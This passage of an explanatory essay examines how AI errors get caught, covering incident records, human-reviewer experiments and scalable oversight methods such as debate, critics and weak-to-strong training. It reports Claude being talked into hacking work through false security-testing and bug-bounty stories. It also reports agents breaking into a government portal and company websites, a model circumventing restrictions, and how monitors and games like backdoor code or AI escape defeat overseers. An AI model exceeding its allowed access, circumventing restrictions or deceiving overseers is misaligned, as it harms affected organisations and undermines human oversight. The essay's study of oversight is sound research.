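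Anthropic reported that the attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Claude had little way to check who was asking, and each task showed it only a fragment of the operation. Anthropic could look at the pattern across many requests, which was much harder to disguise than any single request.

Claude also hallucinated during the campaign. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers who had deceived Claude caught these errors because they had to check its results before using them.

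A similar case followed within months. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes attacks on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The hacker told Claude the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find and report security flaws. Claude objected when told to delete logs, since an honest bug hunter has no reason to hide their actions, but complied after the hacker changed approach. Gambit Security, an outside firm, came across records of the conversations and made the case public.

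Claude had noticed a real clue that the story was false, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a capable system. This was not enough, because the hacker could try again. Repeated attempts gave attackers the same advantage in the prompt injection experiments.

People can sometimes misuse a model without deceiving it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked actor from using Claude to compile the positions of US naval forces from public sources. Schuler's summary of the case mentions no false story told to the model, and much of the work would look the same if a ship enthusiast had asked for it.

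### Who caught the errors, and how quickly

| What the system got wrong | Mistaken or deceived | What caught it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts | Mistaken | Officials who rechecked the intelligence before the boarding | Unknown, but aircraft had already taken off |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented sighting | Mistaken | A spam filter stopped it, and Anthropic later found it in its logs | 72 days until Anthropic found it, 81 until the police knew |
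| Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications | Probably mistaken | The State Department processed none, and Anthropic later reviewed its records | Roughly one to five months until disclosure |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear, but not the Australian government | About three months until the government knew |
| Several chatbots gave some wrong answers about voting | Mistaken | Testers who knew the right answers | Unknown |
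| Claude took a group of hackers for security testers | Deceived | Anthropic, from the sustained pattern of activity | Unknown until detection, then two months until publication |
| Claude accepted a hacker's claim to be working on a bug bounty | Deceived at first | An outside security firm that found the conversations | Two to three months until publication |

The police and the State Department each received the result of an error, and neither seems to have stopped it by discovering the mistake. The tip looked like spam, and the applications were incomplete. The protection these flaws gave may weaken as models improve, because a more capable agent is more likely to write a believable tip and fill in every field.

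The officials in the ship case did check whether the claim was true, probably because boarding a ship is hard to undo. Most outputs don't lead to anything so drastic, and checking them all would cost too much. If an output has a 1% chance of being wrong and a reliable check costs $100, the check is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than $10,000. A user can therefore be right to skip the check on each of a thousand small tasks and still get about ten errors.

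Log searches found errors that nobody affected had noticed, but too late to prevent them. The delay depended mainly on when someone decided to look. Anthropic began its own review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fortune (2026) reports. Without that disclosure, the false tip might still be unnoticed in a spam folder. The earliest simulation incidents that Anthropic found in July dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

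In several cases, whoever caught the error had information that the model lacked or had not used. The officials had the original intelligence, the election testers had the correct answers, and Anthropic could see a whole campaign where Claude saw one task. A checker with better information can correct a more capable system, which is encouraging for oversight, though less so where the system has gathered all the evidence itself.

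Anthropic says it has since built tools that block every case in its October report. It has also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. Blocking the reported cases is only weak evidence that the tools will catch new ones, because their designers knew what they had to catch. Similarly, KataGo's retrained network beat the attacker it had trained against, but then lost to a variation of that attacker.

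### What incident records leave out

An incident record contains only errors that somebody noticed. If Anthropic had not kept its test logs, the Philadelphia tip would probably never have entered the record. The errors most likely to be missing are those that look like normal results, such as a slightly wrong figure in a report that nobody rechecks.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 40 incidents and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first one's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. Together the searches found 50, so about ten were missed. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, which is a real risk when both rely on similar AI models.

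Recorded delays are also too short on average, because errors that take years to find are not yet in the records. If people found half of all errors after one month and the other half after two years, a list compiled a year after the errors happened would contain only the first half. It would show an average delay of one month, when the true average is more than a year.

Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny retells. Google says the model stopped each time. Anthropic did not name the government agencies in its October report, citing security and the agencies' requests, which makes its account harder for outsiders to check. Conrad Stosz of Transluce,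 an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A company that publishes many incidents may have worse systems than its rivals, or it may just search harder and disclose more.

Public databases have these gaps too, and others of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles and labels them as incidents or hazards. One entry, the OECD's *US Navy's 'Project 33' Integrates AI and Robotics to Counter China* (2024), describes a plan to use more AI at sea, although nothing had gone wrong. The number of entries in such a database depends partly on what journalists choose to cover and how the database classifies it.

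Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without a count of all uses. If people use AI agents three times as much and the error rate falls by half, the number of errors still rises by 50%. The list of incidents can therefore grow even as systems become more reliable. The cases above also involve a small model, some of the most capable models of their time and several consumer chatbots, all doing different work, so they can't show whether more capable models make fewer mistakes in use.

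A test with a fixed set of questions, like the one on voting, does have a denominator, but its error rate applies only to the questions the testers chose, and voters may ask easier or harder ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from automated monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single responses, and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, which is one in 500,000. Even such low rates add up over a long task. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a run of 1,000 responses would have nearly a 10% chance of including at least one circumvention. In practice, circumventions probably cluster in a few difficult runs, so the share of runs affected would be smaller. Cases the monitor missed would make the true share higher, and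 nobody can tell from its output how many there were.

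## Experiments on human reviewers

Incident records omit errors that nobody noticed. Researchers can count these errors in an experiment because they know the right answers or have planted the mistakes. In most such experiments, people see an AI's suggestion and then make the final decision, much as a human reviewer would.

### Whether people improve on AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues converted to Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores.

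People with AI help did much better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The size of the difference depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better at it.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
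| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Reviewers usually choose between fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting an output. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the last row of the table, where people made the AI's results worse.

Two of the experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate, suggest why. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's suggestions. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the suggestions, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. If people and the AI made their errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when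 to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so these figures depend on light human review of AI work.

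An average score also counts a disastrous error the same as a minor one. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the most harmful errors.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers compared each radiologist's results with right and wrong suggestions instead of using a separate control group.

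Errors in AI output can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The control group's recommendations had no errors, while the other group's had errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

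The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if scores fell only in those cases, they fell by an average of about 28 points.

However, this difference measures more than automation bias, because the control group had good advice rather than none. Even a doctor in the other group who ignored the AI completely would have missed the three good recommendations that only the control group received. A third group without AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

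Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with a language model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the doctors who had it gained little from its better answers.

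The effect may be weaker in ordinary practice than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. A classifier trained to tell those doctors' notes from the control group's did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But the researchers planted no errors in this comparison, so it does not measure how many the doctors would have caught.

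### Analysts and programmers

Similar problems appear outside medicine. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants and gave some of them a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those using GPT-4. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

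Both experiments used models that are far out of date, and current models would make fewer of these mistakes. The programmers' misplaced confidence is still a concern, because people who feel sure of their work have little reason to recheck it. The intelligence report on the Chinese ship, which an analyst passed on in a familiar official format, may be an example of the same problem.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

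People who use AI regularly may become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, and used it only on certain days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

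The study compared detection rates over time, with no control group of doctors who never used AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed too, although the fall in the detection rate remained after adjustment for age and sex.

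Another figure from the study fits Osmani's explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Busier schedules or different patients could have lowered the rate both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also have lowered both rates, but only if it outweighed the help from the software.

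In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a reliable tool does it, and pay more attention to other parts of their work. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study provides hypotheses that need testing in proper trials.

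A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and compared each doctor's results across the three periods. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

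| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their raw rate of finding polyps after it was removed was also higher than at the start, but some of them did only a few examinations in that period. Once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, although that estimate has its own wide margin of error and the two studies counted different growths. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within months is therefore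 weak. Neither study can show what happens to people who rely on AI for many years or who never learned to work without it.

### Reviewing a system that is rarely wrong

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. That makes about 505 flags, of which only 6 mark actual errors. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, finding those six errors takes about 84 hours.

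Letting the reviewer overrule the system without further investigation would be worse. It would replace 499 correct outputs with wrong ones to fix six, raising the number of errors from 20 to 513. This is one way a person can make a good system less accurate, as happened on average in the meta-analyses. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone changes the output.

In this comparison, an older system that makes 500 errors is easier to supervise. The reviewer catches a larger share of its errors and wrongly flags 5% of each system's correct outputs.

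| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 outputs | 500 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 30% |
| Real errors among the flags | 350 of 825 (42%) | 6 of 505 (1%) |
| Errors missed | 150 | 14 |

The share of errors caught might fall for several reasons. The remaining errors may be the ones that look most like correct work. The reviewer sees, on average, 499 correct outputs for every wrong one, so they get little practice at recognising errors and have good reason to expect the next output to be correct. And when 99% of their flags are false alarms, they learn to doubt their suspicions.

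Even so, the number of missed errors falls from 150 to 14. The number missed is *Np*(1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *p* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors caught. Any system that makes fewer than 150 errors in total results in fewer missed errors than the older system did, even if nobody reviews its work. So people can become much worse at supervising a system while its users encounter fewer mistakes.

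This is good news only if the remaining errors are not much more harmful. In the example, the 14 missed errors would do more damage in total than the earlier 150 if each were, on average, about 11 times as harmful. The calculation also covers only honest mistakes. A system that misled people on purpose could choose the outputs they were least likely to question, and the actual catch rate would then be below 30%.

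### When the reviewer's answer is wrong

All these calculations assume that someone knows which outputs are errors, but even experts may get this wrong for the hardest work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them with internet access.

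GPT-6 Astra's score initially looked lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with GPT-6 Astra's.

When a system is more reliable than its reviewer and the two disagree, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong. If specialists err on 5% of problems and a model errs independently on 2%, the specialist is wrong in about 72% of the cases where exactly one of them is. Counting every disagreement as a model error would then make the model's error rate look more than three times as high as it is.

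Comparing answers still helped, because the disagreements led the specialists to find mistakes in their own work. But comparison would not expose a mistake that the specialist and the model both made, for instance by taking the same faulty formula from the literature. These problems also had definite numerical answers, and a disagreement may be much harder to resolve when a reviewer is judging a strategy or a long report.

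### What European law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their abilities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

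The EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, says that a second person who merely countersigns does not satisfy this rule. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false matches, independently of each other, only 4% get past both. But if both defer to the system on the same plausible matches, nearly 20% could get through.

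None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed it. For the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. For AI in products such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2028.

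In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He thinks these policies make matters worse, because they give officials a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer for a faulty system. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

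Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it regulates the system's design as well as the reviewer, since a provider whose product nobody can interpret would break the rule. Human review also has purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people who have lost a job or a benefit someone to appeal to. People do catch some errors, especially when they are better at the task than the AI.

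These replies justify keeping a person involved, but they don't answer Green's demand for evidence. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI's faults, and many still followed bad advice, which suggests that awareness is not enough. An agency could meet Green's demand fairly cheaply by planting known errors in its reviewers' work, as researchers do, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice without it.

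### Changes that help reviewers

A warning about a particular answer can help more than a general reminder to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the average judgement of three other models. The group shown the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

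The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The light is probably more useful, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and cannot help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. But the light helps only if the other models detect the error, and a green light on a wrong answer might make a doctor trust that answer even more.

The form of an AI's advice can also affect diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and three groups received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than the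 short-answer group.

When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63 to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step explanations and 25 to 31% for those who saw short answers. The list had the highest rate even though it looks like the safest format, because doctors are trained to consider several possibilities. These rates come from only four to seven cases per format, and they include doctors who would have made the same mistake without help.

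GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it explained its steps, which accounts for part of the benefit. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step explanations may therefore improve the advice more than they improve the doctor's ability to check it.

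Another option is to give people and AI different parts of a task, so that people spend less time checking work the AI does better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show a clear benefit (*g* = 0.22). In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results than people alone, and with better results than whichever of people or AI did better alone. This is a correlation between studies, and the tasks that were easy to divide may also have been the ones on which people and AI work well together.

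## Checks by other models and by formal proof

Reviewers need help to find mistakes in a system's work when they cannot follow it. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who worked on hard tasks while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. The meta-analyses of human reviewers suggest that such gains are not typical once the model is better than the person. Many proposals therefore give more of the checking to other models.

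### A model that rechecks its own work

The easiest way to get a model's answer checked is to ask the same model to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a three-step procedure. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and lists any problems, then answers again with access to the review. The table shows how often four models correctly answered school maths problems.

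| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All four models did worse on the maths problems after reviewing their own answers, although GPT-4 Turbo ended up only three questions lower out of 200. On common-sense questions, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so a model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When reviewing was stopped this way, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose to 84.3%.

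A little algebra shows why reviewing is harder for a good model. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*. A review corrects a share *w* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *r* of its right ones. The review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *ar*, or

*w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

To avoid lowering accuracy, the review must correct wrong answers at about 1.6 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong when it starts from Llama 2's accuracy, and at 21 times that rate when it starts from GPT-4's. A review that corrected 40% of GPT-4's wrong answers and made only 2% of its right ones wrong would still lower accuracy slightly.

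Developers have since trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right. A chain of thought that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that never went wrong, so this training can strengthen the habit of rechecking. Models may already have been able to correct their own errors without it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of open models, including models without special training in long reasoning, often repaired errors planted in their chains of thought.

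A planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, since the model might never have made that error itself. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) still described spontaneous self-correction as rare, and said reinforcement learning had made progress mainly by adding outside feedback. More recent models recheck their work far more often, but the agents in Barkan and colleagues' software tasks mostly grew more confident as they worked, whether or not they were succeeding.

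### A second model as critic

In the next proposal, one model answers, another lists the answer's faults, and a person or the first model decides what to change. The critic has no earlier answer of its own to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Whether critics can keep up depends on whether their skill grows faster than the difficulty of criticising the answers.

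Copies of the same model add less as critics than they seem to. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer each maths problem, read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. This took nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote among nine separate answers gave 88.2%. Separate answers contain partly different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out, whereas copies that have read each other's work can settle on the same mistake.

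A critic can be useful even if it cannot supply the right answer. In the trial of doctors, for instance, the models that gave red, amber or green ratings only had to indicate which cases deserved a second look.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic may be wrong or misleading, so debate adds an opponent that can answer it. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns giving evidence and attacking each other's claims. A weaker judge, a person or a model, then decides which side is right. If developers reward the winner, each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

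The judge may need to check only one step of a long calculation. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If they disagree there, the dispute lies in the first half, and if they agree, it lies in the second. After 20 rounds of halving, a single disputed step remains, which the judge can check directly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a general proof by Irving and colleagues from 2018. With perfect debaters, a judge capable of only modest computation can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even one that would take an astronomical number of steps.

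Real debaters are imperfect, and many arguments do not divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw the honest opponent cannot find even though the opponent knows the conclusion is false. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate still gives the right result.

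Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one model that argues for a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. The consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison favours debate partly because the consultant is wrong more often than an ordinary adviser would be, but it is a fair test of what happens when a persuasive adviser is wrong.

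*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and found that the results depended on the judge. People improved, especially those who began with less confidence. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is far from what chance could produce (*p* = 0.044 and 0.068). Both models already got about 85% right before the debates, so these figures provide little evidence about questions far beyond the judge's ability.

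Very weak judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step and presented the judge with a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate for stronger ones. However, two models that share a mistake can reach a consensus on it, with no opponent to object.

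### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

The proposals so far check one answer at a time. Another option, called weak-to-strong generalization, is to train a strong model with weak supervision and hope that it becomes more reliable than its supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this idea, which Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 using a weak model in place of human supervisors.

The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels. A common measure is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

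(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student can outdo its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one example in five at random. Most similar examples still have the right label, so the correct pattern is the easiest to learn. But if the supervisor mislabels every example of a certain kind, the student gets only wrong labels for that kind and will probably learn to copy them. Training can therefore average out the supervisor's random errors (variance) but not its systematic ones (bias).

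Later work has tried to improve the labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that a weaker judge gives a stronger model more accurate rewards after hearing a debate than after questioning a consultant or seeing the answer alone. These experiments all use problems with known answers. A developer supervising a system on unsolved problems could not measure how much of the gap the system had recovered.

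### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent that. From the results, they gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent is ahead by *d* points in a game, the overseer's chance of winning is

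1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% for a deficit of 200 points and 9% for a deficit of 400. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the stronger system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
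|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the right side in Debate half the time, so its figure is less impressive than it looks. The trend is more promising, because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning for the wrong side. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attackers more, but only because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

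All these percentages already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strong system is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, direct oversight has a 15% chance of success. One intermediate model raises the chance to 18%, and adding a second lowers it to 16%.

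The exact rates come from simple games and from models that are now well behind the best. The backdoors, for example, were often obvious to people. More generally, the effect of a capability gap depends on the game, so developers have some choice over how quickly oversight weakens. They can favour arrangements like debate, where extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

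### Errors that checkers share

Repeating a check should make it much more reliable if the rounds are independent, but checks by similar models, or by the same person, rarely are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes each round at most 30% of the time, and all five of five independent rounds at most 0.24% of the time.

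Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of errors. If the second checker misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 6% get past both. One possible cause is a common blind spot, meaning errors that every checker of that kind misses. A blind spot covering about 5.8% of errors would produce the 6% figure if the other misses were independent, and adding more checkers of that kind would soon stop helping.

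| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.8% |

A worse checker with different weaknesses can be more useful as a second check than a good one with similar weaknesses. For example, if one checker misses 10% of errors, adding a similar checker might reduce that to 6%. Adding a checker that misses 30% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce it to 3%.

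In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues argue that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes them worse at overseeing each other. A judge model that shares a misconception with the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right, so the models most like the judge get inflated scores. Developers who chose models by these scores would then favour models whose errors the judge cannot detect.

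Models can also share an error because they read the same misleading material, as the teams in Hu and colleagues' debates did, or because one accepts the reasoning it is meant to check, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. A checker that looks at the evidence without first reading the system's explanation is less likely to repeat the system's mistake.

A developer can measure how often two checkers miss the same error by planting errors, running both checkers and counting the errors that both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

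### Checking that does not depend on trusting the prover

Formal proof avoids the problem of shared misconceptions by using a checker that needs no understanding of the subject. A person or an AI writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The result does not depend on the author's honesty or skill, and the kernel can check a proof even if finding it required extraordinary ability.

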